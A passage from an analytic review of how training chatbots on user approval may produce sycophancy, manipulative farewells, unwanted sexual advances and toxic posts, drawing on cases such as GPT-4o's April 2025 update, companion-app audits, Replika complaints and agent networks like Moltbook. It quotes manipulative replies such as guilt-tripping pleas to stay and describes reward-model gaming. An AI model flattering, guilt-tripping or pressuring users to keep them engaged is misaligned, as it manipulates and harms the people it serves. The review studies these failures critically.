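- Users often leave no thumbs-up on a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the model learns to prefer a wordy answer to a useful question.
- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good wishes.
- Some kinds of conversation collect more positive reactions than others, so the model can score well by recognising a romantic role-play without judging the reply.
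- The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues compare the bias toward endings with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, since "have a good night" does not flatter anyone. The problem looks much more like the goodbyes of Meta's assistant. Nie and colleagues still used the predictions to help choose which replies the chatbot should imitate. This puts gentler pressure on the model, but users' reactions can still shape it.

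Their twelfth version shows that a reward based on annotators' choices can fail too. A reward model rated its replies to real users' messages higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually had a win rate between 50% and 65%. But in the A/B test, the share of people using the characters hardly changed, and those who did use them used them 2.9% less. The model had also started using far more emojis. The team concluded that it had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that did not please people, and they then treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

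A smaller experiment shows how hard such a habit can be to remove. The team deleted every emoji from the reward model's input so that the model could no longer reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Across all 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues count both as improvements, but a chatbot that contradicted people less would probably show the same two changes, and they report no measure of agreement or flattery that could show whether this happened. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, increasing how much people used the characters by up to 19.4%. Some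 of the improvement in engagement came from new features, such as letting users ask for pictures, which raised the share of people who engaged by 1.7%.

Meta has also continued to choose chatbot versions partly by whether users are likely to return. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They used it to help choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The model scores each candidate's replies to a fixed set of 4,832 conversations, and a further step converts the difference in scores into a forecast of engagement over a week.

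The conversion was essential. In 113 comparisons from later A/B tests, the raw scores pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, and the converted scores never did. A model that learned from old conversations which replies bring people back can evidently misjudge a new chatbot badly. Li and colleagues do not report how the preferred candidates' replies differed from the others', or why people returned.

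### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published its account after a public failure. In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. For an April update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. These included more recent data, better use of memories from past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

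*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reconstructs the decision to release the update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI said that the people who tried the update seemed to like it, but did not mention return visits.

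The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was less happy with HH. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it felt off, and their article describes it as too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, though it has since added one, and it let the good results from users outweigh the testers' unease.

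The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- **Friday 25 April:** The update reached everyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of complaints, the company decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage.
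- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday 2 May:** It published its detailed explanation.

Users had complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses and praised whatever they suggested. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

The A/B test may still have been right about the average user, because these complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users and the company has not published the ratings it collected after the launch. Most people may still have liked HH when it disappeared. Some users liked GPT-4o's manner in general. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025 with GPT-5, which validated users less, some said that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. The company kept GPT-4o available after fans objected. Quiroz-Gutierrez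 (2026) reported in *Fortune* in February that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and that plans to retire it had set off new protests.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The reporting on HH makes this remedy look less certain, because HH also did better on daily return visits, which take longer to measure than a thumbs-up. A longer test might have shown people growing tired of the flattery, but it might equally have shown them returning for more of it.

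The company also had little information about the harm a popular version might do. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI is the only one of these companies to report anything close to provocation. It said the update had fuelled anger as well as flattering users, but it gave no examples or figures for the anger, so this could have been common or very rare. The anger also does not imply that users rewarded outrage, since a model that learns to side with angry users will often make them angrier.

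### Why the GPT-4o case has no single known cause

The simplest explanation is that users gave a thumbs-up to flattery and the model learned to flatter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams reached roughly this conclusion and found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its published account. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed, and that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not say in that account what the primary reward was.

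An invented example shows how this could happen without any change in what users like. Suppose the primary reward has a tilt of −0.5, against agreement, and the thumbs reward has a tilt of +1, toward it. The combined tilt is −0.35 if the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total, and +0.1 if it makes up 40%. If a model agrees 20% of the time before training, β is 2, and scores are equal within each group, agreement would fall to 11% with the first mixture and rise to 23% with the second. Attributing the difference to the thumbs reward or to the weakened primary reward would describe the same change in the mixture.

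It is also unclear how much the April update changed OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But in its first statement, the company described learning from these ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models. The update may have turned them into a separate reward, or just given them more influence.

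OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A model that remembers a user's beliefs and hopes has more to agree with, even if its tendency to agree stays the same. The A/B test could also have contributed to sycophancy by favouring the most flattering of several candidate models.

To separate these causes, OpenAI would need to train versions that each leave out one change, then test each for sycophancy. It has not published such a comparison. It tested many of the changes separately before combining them, but it had no sycophancy test at the release stage, so a change could make the model more flattering and still look like an improvement.

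The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, does not provide a clean comparison either. It dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had also begun receiving strange emails in March, weeks before HH, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

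## Intimacy and retention tactics in companion apps

Companion apps sell the feeling of being understood that people described in those emails to OpenAI, so users want some intimacy in the replies. Outside researchers have mostly studied moments when the company's interests and the user's may differ, such as when a user tries to leave, stays away for a day or turns down a sexual advance. They can record what the app does, but finding out why is much harder. A plea to stay could come from training on approval, an instruction in the system prompt, a product feature or the user's choice of a possessive character.

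### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot although they could just close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and that a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to intervene.

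De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.ai and Chai offer many characters, while Replika and Flourish each offer a single companion. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the replies to 200 such farewells per app, each sent from a new account or in a fresh conversation. No person was trying to leave, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells".

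Two authors then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The paper's average of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

The definition is broad enough to include remarks a friend might make innocently. The most common type of reply suggests that the user is leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" If we count only replies that blame the user for hurting the chatbot or pretend to physically restrain them, the average for the five apps falls to at most 13%, which is still high after such a short chat.

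To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. They then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows these results alongside the audit's.

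| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
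| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Guilt ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The 14-fold rise in engagement that the paper highlights is the increase in messages after the curiosity hook, from about a quarter of a message to 3.6. The same hook kept people 82 seconds longer. The comparison favours the tactics somewhat, because they give people something to answer and a plain goodbye does not. An ordinary friendly question might have kept people nearly as long. Participants also said goodbye because the study told them to, so they had no pressing reason to leave.

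### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt right after Jessie's reply, because "manipulation" would be the wrong word if people had stayed out of enjoyment. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the longer stays. Curiosity explained them for the curiosity hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time. This pattern fits short bursts of complaint, such as one participant's response to the physical restraint, "Are you threatening me?"

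The team also read 250 conversations in which participants had written back. In about three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. After Jessie's pleas about being left alone again, one participant reassured Jessie and added, "You take care of yourself too".

These explanations rest on correlations between people's feelings and their behaviour. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence about the curiosity hook. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was about 57 with or without it. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not seem to depend on attachment. The enjoyment score measured whether people expected carrying on to be fun, so it doesn't show whether they liked the extra minute once they had it.

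These experiments are a strong argument against treating conversation length as approval, since curious and angry users both send more messages. A survey asking whether people intend to quit would detect the effects of the guilt and physical restraint tactics but miss those of the curiosity hook, which kept people chatting longest without making them more likely to say they would leave. De Freitas suggests in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are bad at detecting this tactic. The team's own data are less clear. Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so they may notice it but not mind much.

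### Did the apps learn these replies from approval?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from optimisation, prompting or fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common they are. Two of their results hint that the apps were not heavily trained on message counts. Such training should favour the curiosity hook, which drew by far the most messages, but the two most common tactics in the audit drew the fewest. And of the five apps that used these tactics, Chai used them least often, though its training on engagement is the best documented of the six.

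Both hints are weak, because curiosity hooks may be so rare in the base policy that even strong training doesn't make them common, and Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. Not every approval signal favours trying to keep users from leaving, either. Han and colleagues found that training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant say goodbye more often.

Users' choice of characters could explain some of the more dramatic replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters on the screen. A line in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm, written between asterisks, reads like role-play, and a model told to play a jealous boyfriend could produce it without any training on approval. But user approval may still affect which characters become popular. If an app displays its most-used characters first, and people talk longest to possessive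 ones, the app will drift toward possessive replies through selection, without any change to the model's weights. Rates for each character would help to test this, but the paper compares only apps.

Flourish gave none of these replies, and De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a designer's intentions matter. Their reading is plausible, and the result at least shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. But Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, persona and business model, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

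### Daily rewards, notifications and worry

Some retention tactics need no language model. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. The researchers chose these five from a list of more than 130 apps because they had the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise their characters. One researcher followed a script in each app, from signing up to paying and cancelling, and returned after breaks of 4 and 25 hours. Pairs of researchers then annotated the recordings. The table shows which apps had each feature, with "no" where the paper reports none.

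| App | In-app currency for daily visits | In-app currency for turning on notifications | Relationship levels | Response to a message about unsubscribing and deleting the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | No | Yes | Asked why the user wanted to cancel |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Why would you do that?" |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | Yes | A picture of the character, without text |
| HiWaifu | No | No | No | A slightly guilt-inducing message, then the character walked away |
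| Nomi | No | No | No | "Wait, please don't go!" |

All five apps encouraged regular visits. Those without daily rewards used other nudges, such as notifications or messages expressing worry that the user had been away. Rauh and colleagues do not count the worried messages separately, so it is unclear how many of the five apps sent them. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Replika kept a diary of what the character had supposedly done and thought while the user was away.

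Developers programmed the rewards, levels and notification settings as product features. These features still affect approval signals, because a user who opens Paradot to collect a daily reward counts as a returning user whatever the character says. Return visits to such an app are therefore poor evidence that people like its replies.

The responses to the message about unsubscribing are harder to explain. Nomi's plea could come from an instruction to discourage cancellations, or from a model playing a devoted friend without any such instruction. The researchers sent only one message per app, and the same app might respond differently next time.

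Rauh and colleagues tried to separate the interface from the model, which is more than most audits attempt. Of 171 human-like features, they attributed 67 to the interface and 84 to text or images the model had generated, and they could not decide about the other 20. However, the 84 include any features that came from a hidden prompt, training or the character's description.

### Unwanted sexual advances by Replika

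Replika has an unusually long public record of complaints, so researchers can compare the chatbot's behaviour with changes to the product. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of the app from the US Google Play Store, written between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and long reviews and kept only negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 then picked out possible complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800.

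In 177 of these reviews, users described advances that continued after they had objected. Another 106 described unwanted sexual photos or requests for photos, and 21 came from people who said they were minors. In 85 reviews, the app's controls had failed. The chatbot kept making advances after users had downvoted its messages, told it to stop, or set it to act as a friend or brother.

The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews, but they don't measure how often Replika made advances. Most users never write a review, and those who liked the advances had no reason to complain. The timing of the complaints is more informative, though it suggests several causes.

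Replika stopped using OpenAI's GPT-3 around January 2021. By August, wrote Eugenia Kuyda, the head of the company behind the app, it used its own version of GPT-2, tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that this switch to a less constrained model may have contributed to a rise in complaints. The smaller model, the loss of GPT-3 and the tuning on feedback could each have had an effect, and the reviews aren't enough to separate their effects.

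In September 2022, Replika's characters began sending selfies, including erotic ones from female characters. Complaints surged, peaking at almost 3% of the month's reviews in December, when male characters began sending erotic selfies too. In 93 of the 800 reviews, users complained that sexual or romantic conversation had led to a sales pitch, and some described a blurred photo followed by an offer to subscribe. Training on user approval might teach a model to flirt, but developers had to build the paywall. The selfies cannot fully explain the flirtation, because Fortune (2022) had already reported overly flirtatious Replikas in March.

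The app's advertising and original training data could also be causes. Futurism noted that a burst of one-star reviews could coincide with a wave of odd advertisements for the app. Such ads might attract users who wanted sexual conversation, and their reactions could then shape the model that all users shared. Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* suggests that the cause is probably the more than 100 million online dialogues used for training. In that case, the model would have been flirtatious before users gave any feedback.

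If feedback did play a part, it matters whose feedback it was. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research showing that Replika's main users were young men, who were more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots. They warn that a chatbot tuned on this group's reactions may suit other people badly. Replika explains on a help page that it sometimes asks users whether a conversation makes them feel better, the same or worse, and that the answers improve conversations for the whole community. Under such a system, one person's downvotes might barely count against many other people's approval. This could explain why downvoting seemed useless, although the button may just have had little effect.

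Users who had chosen a friend or a brother as their companion had plainly not asked for sex, though other users had. Replika restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, after Italy's data protection authority barred it from using Italians' data. Complaints of harassment then fell sharply, but De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reacted with something like grief. The fall shows that the company could suppress the chatbot's sexual advances, but it is little evidence of what caused them, because a filter can block advances whatever their cause.

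### Loneliness, dependence and benefit

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The researchers wrote system prompts that made the engaging voice more emotionally expressive and the neutral one more professional, so they know where the chatbot's companionable manner came from.

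People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. A prompt may therefore lengthen use a little without any training on approval. An automated classifier flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring users' discomfort or need for space, compared with 3% of messages in text. Fang and colleagues suspect that voice conversations cut people off before they finish speaking, which could account for some of this difference.

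In this trial, heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socialising less. These differences remained after allowing for participants' starting levels, but the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused either change.

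With time of use held constant, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. This comparison is shaky because the voices also changed how long people talked.

The trial also provides little evidence about devoted users of companion apps. More than 70% of participants had never used one, and most showed very little dependence on ChatGPT at the start. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an accompanying paper, reports that participants received $100 for finishing, so daily use was not a sign of enthusiasm. However, those who had used companion apps before did end up more dependent on ChatGPT.

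*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) surveyed active users of companion chatbots and found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Problematic use was highest among users the paper calls "lonely moderate" and "fulfilled dependent". The second name suggests that people can rely heavily on a companion and still feel that it does them good, so time in the app is a poor measure of both harm and approval.

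Many users say they benefit. Rauh and colleagues searched almost 14,000 recent reviews of the five apps they studied and found that human-like behaviour came up more often in favourable reviews than unfavourable ones. One reviewer praised a companion "who feels like a real person in real time". The comparison rests on a few dozen reviews, but it fits what the apps' makers promise. Even some people who complained of harassment had previously valued Replika. One remembered it as "a listener when I had no one else" and found the change painful.

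Controlled studies partly support these accounts. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one of the studies, participants talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A 2026 review, Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira's *Tool or Companion?*, describes some evidence of short-term relief from loneliness and better mood, alongside reports of dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. But trials of relationship-seeking chatbots have found no discernible lasting benefit to wellbeing.

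The short-term benefits seem real, and nothing in these studies suggests that they depend on making it hard for users to leave. An app can make a user feel heard during a conversation and simply say goodbye when the user wants to go.

### Evidence that could identify the cause

A company could find out fairly easily why its chatbot begs people to stay. It could change one thing at a time and send the chatbot the same farewells after each change.

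| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Training on approval | The model before and after that training, with the same prompt and character |
| An instruction in the prompt | The same model with and without the instruction |
| A product feature | Two random groups of users, with the feature switched off for one |
| The user's request | Characters and settings that ask for closeness, and others that do not |

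The company could also test whether its reward model scores pleas to stay higher than plain goodbyes written for the same conversations.

More than one cause may be at work, and the causes can multiply each other's effects. With a reward tilt of 0.5 and a β of 2, training on approval raises the share of farewells that draw a plea from 1% to only 2.7%. But if an instruction to play a devoted partner had already raised that share to 30%, the same training would raise it to about 54%. An engineer who removed the instruction from the trained chatbot might conclude that the prompt had caused nearly all the pleas, although training had added 24 percentage points.

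Outside auditors can't run most of these comparisons. They see the replies but not the prompt, the reward model or the earlier weights, and companies often change several things within a few months, as Replika did. Auditors could most easily test the effect of the user's request, by sending identical farewells to Replika in its friend and romantic partner settings, or to gentle and possessive characters on Character.ai. They could also use the anonymised conversations that Chai's developers released to check whether users wrote more after a plea to stay than after a plain goodbye. That would show whether Chai's approval signal favoured pleas, but not whether training had made them more common.

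## Provocation by bots on public social networks

Conversations on companion apps are private, but on a public network researchers can see both a bot's posts and the reactions to them. People share attacks on their political opponents more readily than praise for their own side, and El and Zou's models became slightly more populist when a simulated audience chose between their drafts. A bot that learned from a live audience might therefore become more provocative. Such a bot is hard to find for study because most bots on public networks don't learn from likes or comments.

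The best-known early failure was Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a teenager that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me", and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Users taught Tay abuse by sending it abusive text, and there is no sign that it learned which of its posts were popular.

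### Toxic posts and engagement on Chirper

Chirper, the network where every account is an AI chatbot, has a long record of how bots react to toxic posts. For *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy collected 7 million English posts that 32,000 accounts wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. They scored each post for toxicity with an automated classifier from Google and counted an account as toxic if any of its posts scored above 0.5. By this measure, 9,813 accounts (31%) were toxic.

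Toxic accounts drew more likes, views and comments per post than other accounts, but the difference was only a fifth of a standard deviation. In 80% of the toxic accounts, non-toxic posts got slightly more engagement than their toxic ones, while in the other 20% the toxic posts got far more.

Both results can be true because the first compares different accounts and the second compares posts within an account. Suppose accounts that are never toxic average 10 reactions per post, while a toxic account averages 12 on its harmless posts and 11 on its toxic ones. The toxic account is more popular, even though its toxic posts average one fewer reaction than its harmless ones. It may be popular because its character is entertaining.

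Busy accounts are also more likely to meet the definition of a toxic account. If one post in 500 is toxic by chance, an account with 50 posts has about a 10% chance of having at least one toxic post, and an account with 1,000 posts has about an 86% chance. If busy accounts also draw more engagement per post, toxic accounts will look more popular even if toxicity doesn't increase engagement.

The 20% could greatly affect training. If four accounts each lose one reaction per toxic post and a fifth gains twenty, toxic posts earn about three extra reactions on average. A developer who trained a single model on the reactions to all five accounts would reward toxicity, even though it reduced reactions for four of them.

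However, the 80–20 split could arise by chance, because reactions on social networks are very uneven. If one post in five gets 50 reactions and the rest get none, the average is 10, and any single post has an 80% chance of falling below it. An account with one toxic post and hundreds of harmless ones would then usually seem to do better without toxicity, and occasionally far better with it, even if toxicity made no difference. Researchers could check this by picking harmless posts at random from the same accounts and running the same comparison on them.

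All the likes and comments came from other chatbots, whose tastes may differ from people's. Hashemi and Macy describe their work as descriptive rather than causal, and do not test whether accounts became more toxic after a toxic post did well. Over time, accounts moved away from their original descriptions and became more like the accounts they were connected to, but their prompts alone could have caused this.

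### Do upvotes change what agents write on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own. The agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Agents typically join through OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), OpenClaw regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and has the agent complete its tasks, such as reading the feed and commenting on a post. As on Chirper, votes can affect an agent only through what it reads.

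Two teams disagree about whether votes have such an effect. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents respond strongly to social rewards. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents' adaptation to votes was indistinguishable from noise. The table compares their methods.

| | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
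| Period in 2026 | 27 January to 28 February | Launch to 8 February |
| Posts collected | 1,044,201 | 290,251 |
| Agents tested | About 45,000 for posting, 9,214 for content | Those with enough posts to fill two successive windows, such as ten posts each |
| Measure | Number of posts, and their match with the agent's self-description, before and after its most upvoted post | Whether later posts moved toward the agent's high-scoring posts and away from its low-scoring ones |
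| Baseline | None for the effect of votes | The same posts with their scores shuffled |

Feng and colleagues calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. They treat a share above 50% as a sign that the upvotes encouraged posting. The share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma (Moltbook's running total of approval) and about 35% among those in the middle.

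But chance would put less than 50% of an agent's posts after its top post, because the top post counts toward the total. If the top post falls at random, 45% of posts come later on average for an agent with ten posts, and 33% for an agent with three. The 35% in the middle is therefore roughly what chance would produce among agents that post rarely. The 60% is higher than chance, but an agent whose top post happened to come in its first week would write most of its posts later even at a steady pace.

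Moltbook's checklist also affects how much agents post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48% after a redesign around 1 March, when Moltbook told agents not to post just because some time had passed.

The evidence on content has a similar weakness. After agents' most upvoted posts, the average similarity between their posts and their self-descriptions fell from 0.345 to 0.256, where 1 is a perfect match, and it fell for 71% of agents. But Feng and colleagues also found that agents' posts and comments matched their descriptions less well as the first week went on, regardless of votes.

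Spam could have exaggerated the fall. On 9 February, 96% of new posts were commands for trading a digital token called mbc-20, and such commands make up 57% of all posts in the dataset. An agent that wrote a popular post in its first week and then started trading tokens would seem to have changed because of the upvotes. The paper does not describe removing these commands from the comparison.

Li and colleagues avoid most of these problems. They divide each agent's posts into time windows and pick out the highest-scoring 30% and lowest-scoring 30% in each. They then check whether posts in the next window are closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. As a baseline, they shuffle the scores, which leaves the agent's change over time intact but removes any information from the votes. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same, for both meaning and word choice.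 Their data also end the day before the flood of token commands.

This is the better test, although it could miss a small effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, so the "high-scoring" and "low-scoring" posts in a window may often have the same score. The test also leaves out agents that post only a few times, and the posts of the most active agents changed least. Upvotes may lead agents to post more without affecting what they write about, in which case the two papers would partly agree.

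Neither team tested whether upvotes made agents more provocative. An agent that wrote more angrily about its usual subject might score almost the same on both measures of content.

### Votes, comments and human steering on Moltbook

Estimates of how much harmful material Moltbook contained depend on the definition of harm. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18% of 228,684 posts as harmful. Zerhoudi and colleagues put 27.6% of about 2.5 million posts and comments into three harmful categories, but these include scams and manipulative rhetoric. The category closest to provocation, which covers insults, harassment and hate speech, made up 3.1%.

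Such material drew few downvotes. The ten accounts that produced the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to one. But Moltbook's agents hardly ever downvote anything, and the ratio across all posts and comments was about 196 to one. Some of the ten accounts also wrote plenty of harmless posts that could have earned the upvotes. The clearest case is an account whose output was 99% harmful, which received 165 of the 218 downvotes but still had 36 upvotes for each downvote. Training a model on these votes would do little to discourage harmful content.

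Comments might reward provocation more than upvotes do. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the accounts with negative karma as provocative, and found that these accounts drew an average of 63 comments. One post had 99,463 comments by the site's own count, but only two upvotes. High comment counts are weaker evidence of argument on Moltbook than on a human network, because about half of first comments arrived within a minute and most comments had no argumentative connection to the post. Zenity Labs attributes much of the commenting to a timer that makes agents return to the same posts every 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*.

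There is some evidence that hostility spreads within a discussion. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The subject of the post could explain part of this difference, and agents may simply match the tone of what they have just read. Most hostile comments got no reply. Agents' comments were also much less hostile than people's comments on Reddit.

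People also steered some of what looked like the agents' own behaviour. In the first days, screenshots of agents calling for the end of humanity spread widely. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled 1.5 million registered agents. It also cites a 404 Media report that a security hole let people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* identified two coordinated spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

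Li tried to estimate human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will make the intervals less regular. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence and 15.3% were regular enough to suggest autonomy. Hostile posts about humans fell from 0.43% of content to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that required agents to be reconnected.

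Irregular timing, however, is a weak sign of a human author. Among the 100 most active lasting accounts, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 had irregular timing, including one that typically acted every 0.012 seconds, too fast for any person. They counted comments as well as posts, so the two measures differ. The fall in hostile posts could also reflect the arrival of tens of thousands of new agents. The security hole is firmer evidence, because it means nobody can assume that an agent wrote a given post, let alone that it learned to do so from upvotes.

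### Grok's replies to people on X

Grok gives a better view of how people react to a public bot, because X users can bring it into their conversations and everyone can see the reply. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) collected 182,707 such conversations from March to early October 2025. An automated classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, for obscenity (150), general toxicity (117), insults (63) and sexual content (36).

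Three people then read all 366 and found that Grok's toxicity was rarely unprompted. Sometimes users had asked it to play a character. One asked it to translate a message of sympathy for flood victims in Nepal into the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing, and it did. In other cases, it copied the user's tone. When a user swore at it while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, Grok swore back and correctly explained how heat affects muscle proteins.

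This shows that Grok can mirror hostile users, but not how often it does. The annotators read only toxic replies, so they did not count the times Grok stayed polite to someone who was swearing at it. Migliarini and colleagues separately looked at users who tried to provoke Grok and found that it usually changed the subject, often with a joke.

Swearing is also a poor measure of provocation, because a polite answer about a war or an election can anger far more people than a profane explanation of muscle proteins. Users often asked Grok to settle political disputes. In one conversation, a user asked which of three Nigerian politicians was the most competent. Grok politely picked one, and another user then called anyone who disagreed an enemy of the nation.

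Excluding the post that started each conversation, Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's did in the same conversation. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity may explain the gap. If they are right about the tone, training Grok to get more replies could push it toward stronger emotion. But people may also reply less because they see little point in answering a bot that they consulted for a fact. Researchers could investigate this by comparing Grok's heated replies with its calm ones in similar conversations, since the dataset includes likes and replies for each.

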